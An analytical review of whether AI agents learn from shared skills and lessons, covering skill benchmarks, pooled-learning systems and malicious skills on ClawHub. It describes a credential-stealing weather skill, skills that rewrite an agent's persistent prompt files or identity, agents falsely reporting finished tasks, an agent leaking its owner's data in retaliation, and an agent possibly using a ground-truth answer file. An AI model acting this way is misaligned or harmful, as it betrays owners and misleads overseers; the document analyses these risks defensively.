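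The optimizing agent could also read the tests and reference solutions for its training tasks, which an assistant agent would not normally have. In the 3D example, its notes refer to the program that had generated the correct files. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only where a program can score the result reliably. A program could check that the physician's podcast exists and has sound, but it could not easily check whether he would enjoy it on his way to work.

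### Finding the instruction that failed

A failed attempt doesn't show which part of a skill to change. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this by checking each instruction in the skill separately. A model reads the log and marks whether the agent followed the instruction, ignored it, or never met the situation it covers.

In one illustration, a skill includes an instruction to give the total of some orders in US dollars. The agent sees that every order is in euros, decides that it has nothing to convert, and fails the task. The instruction was right, so the better revision keeps it and adds that the agent must convert the total even when all the orders are in one currency. Changing what the instruction requires would make the skill worse. If the agent had followed the instruction and still failed, the instruction might be wrong.

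The researchers used 207 tasks from three collections, and their system could revise each skill up to five times. It solved between 64.7% and 70.5% of the tasks, depending on the model. The initial skills, which the models had written before trying the tasks, made little difference. GPT-5.5 solved 90 tasks with them and 88 without a skill, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 71 with them and 73 without.

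The final figures overstate how much the method helps, because the system revised each skill on the same task it was scored on and stopped at the first success. Each extra attempt gave it another chance to succeed by luck. On the 87 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 35 with the original skills and 59 after revision. But when the researchers ran the original skills unchanged five more times, GPT-5.5 solved 48 tasks at least once.

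Tan and colleagues therefore ran the finished skills again. Of the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed at first, it passed an average of 22 with the revised skills and 7 with the original ones. This is good evidence that the revised skills were better for those tasks, but it doesn't show that they would help with similar ones.

A model can benefit from a skill that a different model improved through its own mistakes, though less than from a skill it revised itself. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5's revised skills to other models, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 17 of the same 52 tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18. With the skills they had first written for themselves, each had solved nine, slightly fewer than with no skills at all. With skills they had revised themselves, they solved 26 and 22.

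The pass rates of this method and Skill∞ are not comparable because the two teams used different models, tasks and scoring rules. Tao and colleagues used 83 SkillsBench tasks, counted an attempt as a pass if it earned any credit, and averaged over repeated attempts. Tan and colleagues required full marks but allowed several tries. More than half of their tasks came from other collections, including 70 software tasks that earlier researchers had chosen because they were hard.

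Models can write useful skills if they get to test them, and both papers undermine the early conclusion that they can't. An agent that posts a skill on Moltbook after using it for a month may have tested it in a similar but less systematic way. An agent that posts a skill within hours of writing it probably hasn't, though the two posts could look the same.

### Popular skills on real software projects

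The skills in these experiments were either curated by experts or built for the task. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested skills closer to those an agent might find for itself. It paired each of 98 public software-engineering skills from a skill marketplace's leaderboard with a GitHub project. For each project, a model wrote ten requirements that the skill should help with, and these were turned into automatic tests using a separate set of instructions. Four configurations attempted every requirement with and without the skill, which gave 3,920 comparisons.

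Agents passed 76.6% of the tests on average without the skills and 76.9% with them. Of the 98 skills, 92 had no statistically significant effect, four helped, and two did harm.

The true number may be even lower than six. The researchers used the usual threshold for significance, under which about one useless skill in 20 will seem to have an effect, so testing 98 skills could produce up to five false results.

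At least one of the four successes looks real, because the logs show how the skill helped. It covers Viper, a library for handling a program's settings, and raised the share of tests passed by 17.7 percentage points. The task's requirements assumed that the agent would use Viper, but in half of the attempts without the skill, the agent never added it and wrote its own code instead. The most harmful skill, on a way of running several operations at once in Python, lowered the share of tests passed by 17 points. Agents copied its templates so closely that they violated the task's explicit instructions, for example by putting required files in the wrong place.

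The researchers loaded each skill in full at the start, so the agents' failure to benefit can't be because they overlooked the skills. A poor match between the skills and the work doesn't explain it either, because the requirements were based on the skills. But the test left the skills little to add. Each requirement came with detailed criteria for success, so the agent already had much of the information a skill might have given it. Models also know more about programming than about almost anything else. In the February version of SkillsBench, curated skills added just 4.5 points in software engineering, compared with 51.9 in healthcare.

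Han and colleagues argue that the same skill can help in one configuration and hurt in another. When they ran one model in two kinds of agent software, the effect of 40 of the 98 skills changed direction. This is weak support, because even if most skills did nothing, chance would make many look slightly helpful in one test and slightly harmful in the other.

Almost none of these skills made a measurable difference, even though people had pushed them up a leaderboard, so a skill's popularity doesn't show that it is useful. An agent that recommended one on Moltbook might sincerely report that its work had gone well, but the work would probably have gone just as well without the skill.

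### How ClawHub skills perform

*WildClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in six categories, includes the closest thing to a test of ClawHub skills in use. For each category, the researchers gave the agent the three most downloaded relevant skills on ClawHub, and performance improved in all six.

This is encouraging, because agents and owners may well choose by downloads too. But one of the three skills for the coding category, called "architecture", is apparently about buildings, since it offers guidance to homeowners, students and professionals. It seems unlikely to improve an agent's code. The other two skills may have produced the gain, or the agent may have done better for reasons unrelated to the skills. The example also shows that a search by name and popularity can easily turn up a skill for a different job.

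*MacAgentBench* (2026) tested OpenClaw and other agents on Mac computers. With Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw completed 89.4% of the tasks that its skills covered, while AgentS3, a rival system without skills, completed 84.3%. On tasks with no matching skill, OpenClaw completed 45.6% and AgentS3 48.8%. This is what one would expect if the skills helped. OpenClaw's lead over a simple baseline was much larger, at 33.5 points on the covered tasks, and the paper presents this as confirmation that skills bring substantial gains. With Claude, though, that lead was almost as large on tasks without a skill, at 29.4 points. The systems differ in many other ways, so a better test would be to run OpenClaw on the same tasks with its skills removed.

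Neither benchmark measures how well agents perform while working for their owners. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how well OpenClaw agents did their regular jobs before and after installing a skill they found through ClawHub or Moltbook.

### Choosing a skill

ClawHub gives agents little help in judging whether a skill works. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that ClawHub's own checks are mostly about security. They scan for malware and hidden instructions, and a language model checks, for example, whether a skill's permissions fit its stated purpose. Another marketplace, SkillHub, also rates skills for practicality and output quality.

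A skill's popularity partly reinforces itself. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026), a study of ClawHub, points out that search rankings, stars and download counts can all increase the adoption of a skill, including a harmful one. If agents install the skills ranked highest by downloads, those counts will rise further without anyone having learned whether the skills help.

A good skill also has to suit the owner. The physician's podcast skill was built for one newsletter and one listener. Someone whose newsletter is mostly charts, or who wants five minutes of audio instead of 20, would have to adapt it, which might save little time over asking a capable model to write a new one.

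Installing every skill that looks promising also has problems. In SkillsBench, tasks that came with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. These were different tasks, so the number of skills may not be the cause. The skills in SkillsBench were at least relevant to the task, whereas an agent with 50 skills from ClawHub has to pick the right one from a list of names and descriptions, which many authors write badly.

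### Whether anyone keeps skills up to date

The best evidence on how authors write and maintain skills comes from GitHub. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 84,200 skills there up to April 2026. Of them, 28.9% did not specify when an agent should use them, and 7.5% did not describe what they did. An agent may never open a skill with these gaps, however good the rest of it is.

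Most of the skills (58.5%) had gone through fewer than five revisions. More than four fifths of revisions came within a week of the previous one, which suggests that authors typically fix a skill soon after writing it and then leave it alone. Skills in general are probably revised even less, because the researchers started with about 296,000 possible skill files and included only those with more than three recorded versions.

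A skill can stay current without being revised. The method for estimating floods, for example, will probably be the same next year. But a skill that depends on a website, a program or another company's service can stop working when any of these changes. The skills with the most revisions were mainly of this kind, with scripts and documents tied to a particular project. If the author fixes such a skill, an agent that copied it earlier still has the old version until the agent or its owner fetches the new one.

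An agent could cope with an outdated skill if it noticed the error, but Huang and colleagues found that only 35.2% of skills included steps for checking the result, and about half explained what to do when a step failed. If the medical newsletter changed its layout, a borrowed podcast skill without such a check might record the unsubscribe notice, and the physician would have to discover the error.

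## Whether one agent's experience helps another when the exchange is organised

Several teams have built systems that collect skills and lessons from agents, check or edit them, keep them up to date, and deliver them to other agents. If agents can learn from each other at all, they should do so more easily through these systems than on an open forum.

### One agent teaches another

The simplest arrangement is to ask one agent to teach another. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines for two weeks while twenty researchers used and attacked them. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a chat server with their owner, Andy. People had helped Doug learn to download research papers, and the researchers prompted it to teach Mira.

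Doug began with a command for downloading a PDF from a preprint server. Mira had no browser on its machine, so it tried the command and got a file of only 1.9 kilobytes. The server had sent a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, instead of the paper. The paper's abstract page gave the same result.

Doug had downloaded the same paper earlier that day without trouble and guessed that the server had not yet flagged Doug's machine. It suggested that Andy could post the PDF, Mira could try a second address for the same site, or a browser could get past the CAPTCHA. It also posted the script it had used to set up its browser. Mira tried the second address, and it worked.

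Doug's first instructions failed because Doug assumed Mira's machine was like its own. A skill file downloaded from ClawHub can fail for the same reason, but Mira could report the error to Doug and get a different answer. Few authors on Moltbook return to their own threads, so Mira would probably have been left with the failed command there.

One prompted case can show that this kind of teaching is possible, but not how often it works or whether Mira needed a teacher. Both agents ran on the same model, so Mira might have thought of the second address by itself after another failure or two. To find out, the researchers would have needed to run a similar agent on the same kind of machine with nobody to ask. The dialogue in the paper ends with the download. Shapira and colleagues write that the exchange gave Mira a browser for future tasks, but they don't report a later session in which Mira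 used one or fetched another paper.

Doug and Mira also shared their experience without being asked to. A researcher had separately asked each of them to move a file, and Doug had refused while Mira had complied. When Andy reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was following the same pattern with both of them. She would start with a conversation about research, ask for a list of files, and then ask the agent to move some. Mira agreed that it had been too trusting, asked Andy for guidance, and said it would refuse such requests from the researcher in future.

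This is closer to learning between peers, because Doug volunteered a lesson from its own experience and Mira adopted it as a policy. But Shapira and colleagues don't report whether Mira followed the policy when someone next asked it to move a file. Mira's announcement is weak evidence that it did, especially since several agents in the same study reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

### Pooling the sessions of many users

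*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Alibaba that uses records of many people's OpenClaw sessions to improve a shared set of skills. This passes experience between agents that never talk to each other.

Each agent works for its own user and uploads a record of every session. The record contains the user's request, the agent's actions, the results and errors, and the final answer. The researchers keep the intermediate steps because most faults in a skill are procedural, such as a wrong argument format or a missing check, and these don't show in the final answer.

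A central system groups the sessions by the skills they used. If a skill worked for one user and failed for another, comparing the two sessions may reveal a condition missing from the skill. Sessions that used no skill form a separate group, which the system searches for recurring procedures worth turning into new skills.

An agent called the evolver then reads each group of sessions with the current skill. It can refine the skill, create a new one, or skip the group if the evidence is too weak. Its instructions are to preserve whatever the successful sessions relied on and not to blame the skill for an agent's mistakes. For example, if the skill gave the right address for a service and the agent ignored it, the skill should stay as it is.

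The system tests each proposed change at night. It picks relevant tasks from the day's sessions, runs them with the old and new versions of the skill on users' idle machines, and has a model compare the outcomes. If the new version does better, all the agents get it the next morning. If not, the system keeps it on file but does not distribute it.

Ma and colleagues argue that pooling is necessary because one user rarely produces enough sessions to tell a general fault from a quirk of that user's setup. They tried the system with eight simulated users over six days on tasks from WildClawBench. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max ran the agents, the evolver and the nightly tests. They report results for four of the benchmark's six categories.

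| Category | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 6 | Change to the skills just before the last rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 60.34% | One rewritten skill |
| Search and Retrieval | 22.73% | 30.00% | 34.55% | None |
| Creative Synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | 21.80% | One new skill |
| Safety and Alignment | 24.00% | 24.00% | 32.00% | None |

All four scores rose, but the later figures don't seem to be fresh measurements. The Social Interaction score is 60.34% on each of the last five days, and a language model repeating long tasks would rarely get the same result to two decimal places. The paper describes the figures as tracking the best set of skills carried forward from night to night. A score kept this way can rise after a good retest but doesn't fall after a bad one.

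According to the nightly logs, the system accepted an update in every category on the first night. On later nights it rejected 13 of the evolver's 15 proposed sets of changes. The two it accepted were in Safety and Alignment, where the score stayed at 24%. That score rose to 32% only after the system retested the existing skills and happened to get a better result. The second rise in Search and Retrieval, from 30.00% to 34.55%, also followed a retest with no new skill.

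These two rises could easily be luck. WildClawBench has 60 tasks in six categories, about ten in each, so one task can move a category's score by several points. The researchers attribute the improvement in Search and Retrieval to a series of better skills, ending with one for planning searches within constraints, but according to their log, the system rejected that planning skill.

The three remaining increases, all on the second day and between 6 and 10 points, may be effects of new skills. The new Search skill has agents confirm that a file exists before they open it, and the Creative one has them check the contents of the working folder. This advice is plausible but modest. The rewritten Social skill is called "03_task6", apparently after a benchmark task, and one of its steps is to confirm the contact details of a chief operating officer. The users worked on the same benchmark that was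 used for the scores, so the evolver may have fitted some skills to particular tasks.

A more serious doubt is that, in one of the paper's examples, the evolved skill may have led the agent to the answers. The agent had to write a program that finds objects in test images and saves their positions. The skill encouraged it to look for files related to the task, and it found one named gt_boxes.json. In computer vision, "gt" usually stands for "ground truth", so this file may contain the correct positions. The paper presents the discovery as a sign of robustness and doesn't explain what was in the file or how the agent used it.

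In a smaller test with three custom requests, the average score rose from 30.4% to 72.5% after one round of evolution. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the shared skill supplied details agents had been missing, such as the required location or format. The score for extracting deadlines, which takes more judgment, rose by only 6.9 points. Once one agent has learned where to save a report, others in the same environment don't need to repeat the search. But the information may be useless on a machine with different folders, just as Doug's first command was useless to Mira.

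### The comparison SkillClaw needs

The trial could not show that sharing produced the gains, even if they were all real, because it compared the agents with their own starting point rather than with agents whose skills improved separately. One user's failures might have been enough for the evolver to infer that agents should check whether a file exists. Skill∞, in which an agent tested and revised its own skills, improved them without any other user's experience.

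A fair trial would add a second group of eight users with the same evolver and nightly tests, but keep each user's sessions separate. Both groups would then try new tasks. If the pooled group did better, sharing would be the likely reason. Ma and colleagues report no such group, so their results can't be attributed to sharing.

### Shared stores of lessons

SkillClaw's agents don't choose what to pass on. In cq, an open-source system from the company Mozilla AI, the agent decides. The announcement, *cq* (2026), describes it as something like Stack Overflow for agents, and it has four main operations:

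- An agent *queries* the store before it starts unfamiliar work or retries after an error.
- If the agent discovers something that would save others time, it *proposes* a short lesson.
- Agents that find the lesson correct *confirm* it, which raises its confidence score from an initial 0.5.
- Agents that find it wrong or out of date *flag* it.

In a hypothetical example from Mozilla AI, the payment company Stripe responds to a program that sends too many requests by returning a code that normally means success and putting the error message in the body of the reply. An agent that doesn't know this may write code that treats failed requests as successful. A one-sentence warning from another agent would prevent the mistake.

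The company's motto is that "knowledge earns trust through use, not authority", but its hosted service has so far relied more on authority. According to the launch post, *cq exchange* (2026), all agents can read the public collection but only Mozilla AI can add to it. Users' own lessons stay in private storage unless they run a shared server. The company acknowledges that a global store can't stay relevant if only its staff contribute to it, and it planned to let outsiders nominate lessons. Until then, agents that read the public collection learn from lessons Mozilla AI has selected rather than directly from strangers' agents.

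Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, started from a narrower problem. Coding agents often use outdated commands because the examples in their training data are old. His Context Hub gives them current documentation for software services. He planned to add sharing between agents but had not yet implemented it when he wrote his first letter about the project, *Crowdsourced Context for Coding Agents* (2026). A week later, in *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work* (2026), he reported early work on letting agents send feedback when they find a bug or a better method. He had found Moltbook's conversations about souls "mildly entertaining" and thought there was room for a more practical network.

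According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Use Context Hub (chub) to Build a Companion Relevance Engine*, an agent using Context Hub can attach notes to a document for its own later use, while its feedback goes to the people who maintain the document. Other agents benefit only after a maintainer acts on that feedback. Ng suggested that agents might someday update the documents themselves.

Stack Overflow has since built its own version, in which agents search for an existing answer first and draft a post if they have to solve the problem themselves (Stack Overflow, 2026). Agents are instructed to show the draft to their owners before publishing it. Agents and developers who later try the solution report whether it worked. Neowin's *Stack Overflow is launching a version of itself for AI agents* adds that the site ties each contribution to the reputation of the developer behind the agent. That gives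 readers better evidence of reliability than the name of a Moltbook account, although a reputable developer's agent can still make mistakes.

Mozilla AI and Ng give good reasons to expect these stores to save work, but their posts don't measure whether agents complete more tasks with them.

### A company's shared memory

Companies may gain more from such a store than the public does. Much of what a programmer needs to know about a company's internal software has never been on the internet, so no model learned it in training. In *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents*, Dhanyamraju and Raghav (2026) describe a system used by selected teams at the software company SAP.

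They criticise cq for relying on agents to recognise that a lesson is worth sharing, which an agent trying to fix a bug may never do. At SAP, the coding assistant writes notes in designated memory files as it works. When it finishes a task, a script checks whether those files have changed and, if so, asks the developer for permission to submit the changes.

A series of programs and agents then turns each submission into questions and answers, checks it for passwords, personal data and unsafe code, compares it with existing entries, and adds labels and links. Coding assistants can search the finished entries while they edit or debug, and can vote on whether an entry helped.

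To keep a few early votes from counting too much, the system calculates a feedback score as

B = (vR + mC) / (v + m)

where v is the number of votes, R is the share that are positive, C is the score expected before any votes, and m is the weight given to that expectation. If C were 0.5 and m were 10, two positive votes out of two would give 0.58, while 90 out of 100 would give 0.86. The overall trust score also takes account of an entry's age, examples and warnings. The developers have not yet checked whether entries with high scores help agents more.

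By July 22, 2026, the system had processed 900 submissions, of which 483 produced 1,144 entries and 417 produced none. Developers reviewed some of the 417 and found that almost all repeated what the store already contained. If that holds for the rest, nearly half of all submissions repeated lessons already in the store, which supports the idea that agents and developers keep rediscovering the same things. The figures don't show that the store prevents this, and Dhanyamraju and Raghav are still evaluating its effect on coding tasks.

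### Sharing compared with isolation

An experiment in the video game Minecraft included a group that worked without sharing. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) put three agents in separate copies of the same world for 30 game days. The agents started with no stored knowledge, set their own goals, and acted by writing short programs.

At the end of each day, every agent sorted what it had learned. It kept memories of particular places and events private, and shared general lessons and working code with the group by two different routes.

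Every two days, a model called the aggregator merged the agents' written lessons into a shared network of notes. When several agents had worded the same lesson differently, it combined the versions and recorded that more than one agent had confirmed the lesson. If two lessons conflicted, it first checked whether each held under different conditions, such as by day and by night, and corrected one only if it was wrong.

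Code went to the other agents unchanged, and only its author could revise or withdraw it. For example, on the second day an agent named Carol wrote a skill for digging a staircase to the surface. All three agents used it from the third day on, and by the end the other two had called it 81 times.

The main measures of progress were obtaining obsidian and reaching the Nether, another region of the game. To get obsidian, a player pours water on lava and mines the resulting rock with a diamond pickaxe. The player can then use it to build the frame of a portal to the Nether. Yuan and colleagues ran ten groups of three agents in each condition, all using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

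| Condition | Deaths per agent | Agents with diamond tools | Agents with obsidian | Agents in the Nether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own memory and merged sharing | 16.2 | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Own memory, no sharing | 17.4 | 21 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Own memory, lessons shared without merging | 17.6 | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| No lasting memory, no sharing | 27.9 | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

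The paper mainly compares the first and last rows, but the agents in those rows differ in memory as well as sharing. Agents in the second row kept their own notes and skills without seeing anyone else's, and they already had about 90% of the reduction in deaths, so sharing added little to survival.

Sharing may have helped more with exploration, since three times as many agents got obsidian with sharing as without. But agents in the same group influence each other, so it is fairer to compare groups. At least one agent got obsidian in four of the ten groups that shared and in two of the ten that didn't. If sharing had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 63% of the time. Yuan and colleagues think sharing helped, though they acknowledge that ten groups per condition are too few to determine which components the results depend on.

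The small difference is surprising because the agents used each other's work so much. By day 30, an agent could draw on about 132 skills, including 44 it had written, and 62% of its skill calls were to another agent's code. Calls to a teammate's skill failed slightly less often than calls to an agent's own, at 5.6% against 6.9%. However, a call counted as successful if it ran without an error, even if it didn't achieve what the agent wanted. Agents working alone may also have written similar skills for themselves, since they wrote about 40 each. The experiment shows that agents can readily run each other's code, but it is weaker evidence that they do better because of it.

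The setup in the third row is the closest to an open forum. The agents still shared code, but the system added their written lessons to the common store word for word. None got obsidian, and fewer got diamond tools than when they shared nothing. Two agents had the complete procedure for making obsidian and still failed after following it for days. The researchers suspect that repeated accounts of the same failure crowded out the rule the agents needed. That would be a good reason to edit shared lessons, but here too the differences could be due to chance.

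The result also calls for caution because every agent explored the same terrain. The agents had instructions to leave coordinates out of shared lessons, but Yuan and colleagues did not check whether they complied. A note with the location of diamonds would have helped the other agents but would be useless in a different world.

The researchers also tested whether knowledge could be passed to a new group. They gave the notes and skills from one DeepSeek group to agents running on a weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Seven of these nine agents found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started with nothing, and they averaged 19.7 deaths each rather than 25.7. This is encouraging evidence that one group's records can help agents that never met it, even on a different model. But each condition had only three groups, and the comparison again doesn't show whether one experienced agent's records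 would have helped as much as those of three.

### What these systems have that a forum lacks

An agent in one of these systems usually has a task at hand when it gets another agent's lesson. Mira was trying to get a paper, so it could tell at once that Doug's command had failed. But an agent that reads a tutorial on Moltbook during a scheduled visit may have no use for it until weeks later, if at all.

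Some of the systems also test what they distribute. SkillClaw runs the old and new versions of a skill, and OpenKAGE counts how often each skill raises an error. Unlike upvotes and enthusiastic comments, these are tests of the skill itself, though such tests can be flawed, as the file of possible answers shows.

Attribution lets results reach someone who can act on them. In OpenKAGE, errors count towards the record of the skill's author, whichever agent made the call, and the author sees a sample of the error messages that night. A Moltbook author would rarely learn that a skill had failed on someone else's machine. OpenKAGE authors made 151 revisions to skills that agents then used again, and the failure rate for those skills fell from 31.3% to 7.3%. Some of that improvement was to be expected even without the revisions, because authors usually revised skills after an unusually bad spell.

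Finally, these systems deliver lessons when agents need them. OpenKAGE searches the shared notes when an agent sets a goal, and an assistant can consult SAP's store while debugging. On Moltbook, an agent mostly sees whatever is near the top of the feed.

It is unclear which of these features matters most. No agent got obsidian when Yuan and colleagues gave agents a plain list of notes without using the links between them, or when they removed agents' private memory. Obsidian was too rare an achievement to separate the effects of the two changes.

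### Whether an editor's lessons come from peers

In many of these systems, an editor decides what other agents receive. If peer learning means a lasting change that comes from another agent's material, Carol's staircase skill clearly qualifies, because the other agents ran exactly what Carol wrote. The merged notes in OpenKAGE qualify too, just as people who read an edited handbook still learn from the engineers who contributed to it. The aggregator rewords and combines the notes, but the agents drew the lessons from their own experience.

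SkillClaw is a harder case because its agents only supply records of their work, and the evolver draws the lessons from them. One agent's problems may well help another avoid the same ones, but the agents don't teach each other. A successful trial with a no-sharing control would therefore show that one agent's experience can help another, but not that agents are good teachers.

Context Hub is even further from peer learning, because people decide how to change the documents. An agent's bug report may prompt a change, but the next agent reads what a maintainer wrote.

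A central editor also has much more influence than any single peer. Every agent gets the evolver's improvements the next morning, along with any mistakes that pass the nightly test. Moltbook's instruction file gives Moltbook similar power. Owners may also have less say, since SkillClaw collects sessions and updates skills in the background, whereas SAP asks developers to approve each submission. The physician's podcast skill could change overnight because of what happened to someone else's agent, without his own agent reading any posts.

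## Whether agents can tell useful shared skills from harmful ones

An agent follows a harmful skill the same way it follows a useful one, so a skill that steals passwords can change the agent's behavior as lastingly as one that makes podcasts. Some harmful skills also do the job they advertise and may therefore help with the owner's work.

Some harmful skills also change the agent's other files. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), an analysis by a malware-scanning service, describes a skill presented as the first AI religion. Its installer adds reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw loads in every session, and the reminders may stay there after the owner deletes the skill. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, includes examples that rewrite the agent's prompt to give it a new identity. No study has shown a useful tip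 from Moltbook having such a lasting effect, so an agent that can't tell useful skills from harmful ones may be better off without shared skills.

### The weather skill

In late January 2026, an agent called Rufio scanned all 286 skills on ClawHub, then known as ClawdHub, using YARA rules, which search files for patterns typical of malware. One skill, disguised as a weather tool, read the file where agents kept their access keys and sent the contents to an outside address. Another agent, Eudaemon_0, reported the result on Moltbook under the title "The supply chain attack nobody is talking about: skill.md is an unsigned binary".

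According to The AI Times' *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* (2026), the post proposed that authors sign their skills, that each skill come with a record of its origins and a list of the access it needs, and that the community audit skills together. In Chen and colleagues' data, which run to mid-February, the post had 4,936 upvotes, twice as many as the podcast tutorial, and 112,796 comments, many of them probably automated.

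On February 5, VirusTotal described a "Weather Data Fetcher" skill that fetched the weather but also sent the owner's keys to an outside address. This closely matches the post's description, so the stealer was almost certainly real. Other parts of the story, including the claim that most agents install skills without reading them, rest only on Eudaemon_0's word.

It is also unclear how much of the detection work an agent did. Permiso, a security firm, writes that it developed dozens of detection rules together with Rufio, so professionals contributed to at least some of Rufio's work. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes a larger audit from about the same time, in which Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security firm, worked with Alex, an OpenClaw agent he had set up to help him. They found 341 malicious skills among 2,857.

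Chen and colleagues write in their March paper that, within 24 hours of the discovery, agents built tools for checking skills. This would be the best evidence that the warning changed what agents did, but the paper gives two accounts that don't quite match. In one, several agents respond to the weather skill. In the other, an agent reports a weakness in a shared skill file that could let outsiders give agents instructions, and a single agent builds a tool that others then improve. The accounts could describe separate events or the same one. Neither account includes how many agents used a tool or whether it caught anything.

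By February 16, Koi had found fake security scanners among the malicious skills on ClawHub. An agent that took the warning seriously and looked there for a scanner could have installed more malware.

### Whether agents warn one another

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) offers the most hopeful evidence that agents police what they share with each other. Manik and Wang used a public archive of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents to study how often agents urge each other to act and how others respond.

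The researchers scored each post by how often it used cues such as commands ("run", "execute"), words of obligation ("must", "should") and signs of a tutorial ("how to", "steps"). They classed a post as "action-inducing" if it had at least one cue, as 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. They also used keywords to sort the comments into endorsements ("good idea"), warnings or objections ("unsafe", "don't do this"), hostile remarks and everything else.

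Most comments fell into the last group, and endorsements outnumbered warnings. But replies to action-inducing posts had a larger share of warnings, and a slightly smaller share of endorsements, than replies to other posts. Hostile remarks were rare on both kinds of post. Manik and Wang conclude that agents regulate one another selectively, even without a moderator.

The pattern may be real, but it doesn't show that agents can recognise a harmful instruction. The score measures whether a post urges action, not whether the action would do damage, so the podcast tutorial could score as high as a harmful post. A better test would compare replies to harmful instructions with replies to harmless ones.

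The keywords also can't distinguish an objection to a post from agreement with a warning in it. Eudaemon_0's post urged agents to be careful about what they installed, so a comment agreeing that unsigned skills are "risky" would count as a warning against the post. Security posts attract this kind of comment and often contain instructions, so they alone could produce much of the difference.

Even the 18.4% is hard to interpret. The cues include words as common as "do" and "use", and Chen and colleagues found that the median post in the forum's first eleven days had 486 characters, or about 80 words. Far more than a fifth of such posts should contain a cue, so Manik and Wang may have used a narrower list than their description suggests. They also call the difference in warnings significant without reporting a statistical test, and they had only about one comment for every seven posts. They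 acknowledge that they could not tell whether any agent followed an instruction.

Chen and colleagues describe a clearer case of agents objecting to harm. When one agent leaked its owner's private information in retaliation, others called the leak "digital arson" and proposed ways to isolate secrets. That harm was easier to see than the harm in a malicious skill, which usually looks like a useful one.

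### Karma and leaked keys

Agents that recognise a good skill could help others find it by voting. Upvotes brought attention to Eudaemon_0's warning, but agents vote too rarely for this to work on most posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that a post's upvotes had almost no correlation with its length (0.06) or with whether it had a link (0.02). This is only weak evidence that upvotes are unrelated to quality, because a long post with links can still be a bad one.

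The agent with the most karma on the forum had about 235,000 points but only four posts. Those posts can't have earned that much, since no post on the forum had more than 7,858 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the points came from outside the normal system. An agent that used karma to decide whose skills to install would have trusted this account more than any other.

The same researchers found that agents had posted API keys and login tokens, and that these stayed up without moderation. Anyone who copies them can potentially get into the owner's accounts. The researchers blame the lack of working votes and social norms, but that can only be part of the reason, because agents can't delete each other's posts. Moltbook can, and it removed spam in February. The researchers also list 12,470 Ethereum addresses among the risks, but these are less serious because people give them out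 to receive payments.

The leaked keys are still a bad sign for skill-sharing. An agent that doesn't recognise that it should keep its key out of public posts may not object when a skill includes a request for the key.

### How many skills are malicious

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from under 0.2% to about 20%. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest count for ClawHub. Its scanner traces how data moves through a skill's written instructions and code together, since either can look harmless alone. The scanner flagged 2,473 skills in an April 20 snapshot. The researchers ran these in isolated environments, reviewed the results by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious.

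*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), by Koc, Rivera and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published ClawHub's own automated verdicts as of May 31. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven directories, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites an earlier study by Liu and colleagues that drew on several directories. Koi, which sells security products, reported the highest share of harmful skills among those it checked.

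| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |
| *MalSkills*, seven directories | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% |
| Koc and colleagues, ClawHub, May 31 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, ClawHub, April 20 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Koi, ClawHub, mid-February | Over 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| Koi, ClawHub, about February 1 | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |

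Koi's shares are higher mainly because one campaign uploaded many malicious skills to ClawHub while the directory was still small. *SkillSieve* (2026) attributes 335 of the first 341 malicious skills to that campaign. ClawHub then grew quickly, and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 65,175 listings on June 22.

The 20% figure is doubtful. *SkillGate* (2026) equates it with 1,184 malicious skills and *SKILLLITE* with just over 800, but these can't both be a fifth of a directory of the same size. Both counts are well under a fifth of the 10,700 skills that Koi found in mid-February.

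Even in the April snapshot, two publishers had published 88% of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. Without those two, the malicious share of skills would have been about 0.1%. By July 15, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills were still identifiable in ClawHub's records. These figures are minimums because the researchers reviewed only skills their scanner had flagged, but a skill chosen at random was very unlikely to be malicious.

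*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers in the February campaign gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. Agents don't choose skills at random, and one that installed the most popular match for its task would have been more likely to get a malicious skill than the share of malicious listings suggests.

Many more skills raise concerns without being malicious. Koc and colleagues report that ClawHub classed 25,504 skills (38%) as suspicious. A skill may get this label because it asks for more access than it needs or handles a password carelessly. Such a skill could still harm the owner through bad design.

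### What the directories check

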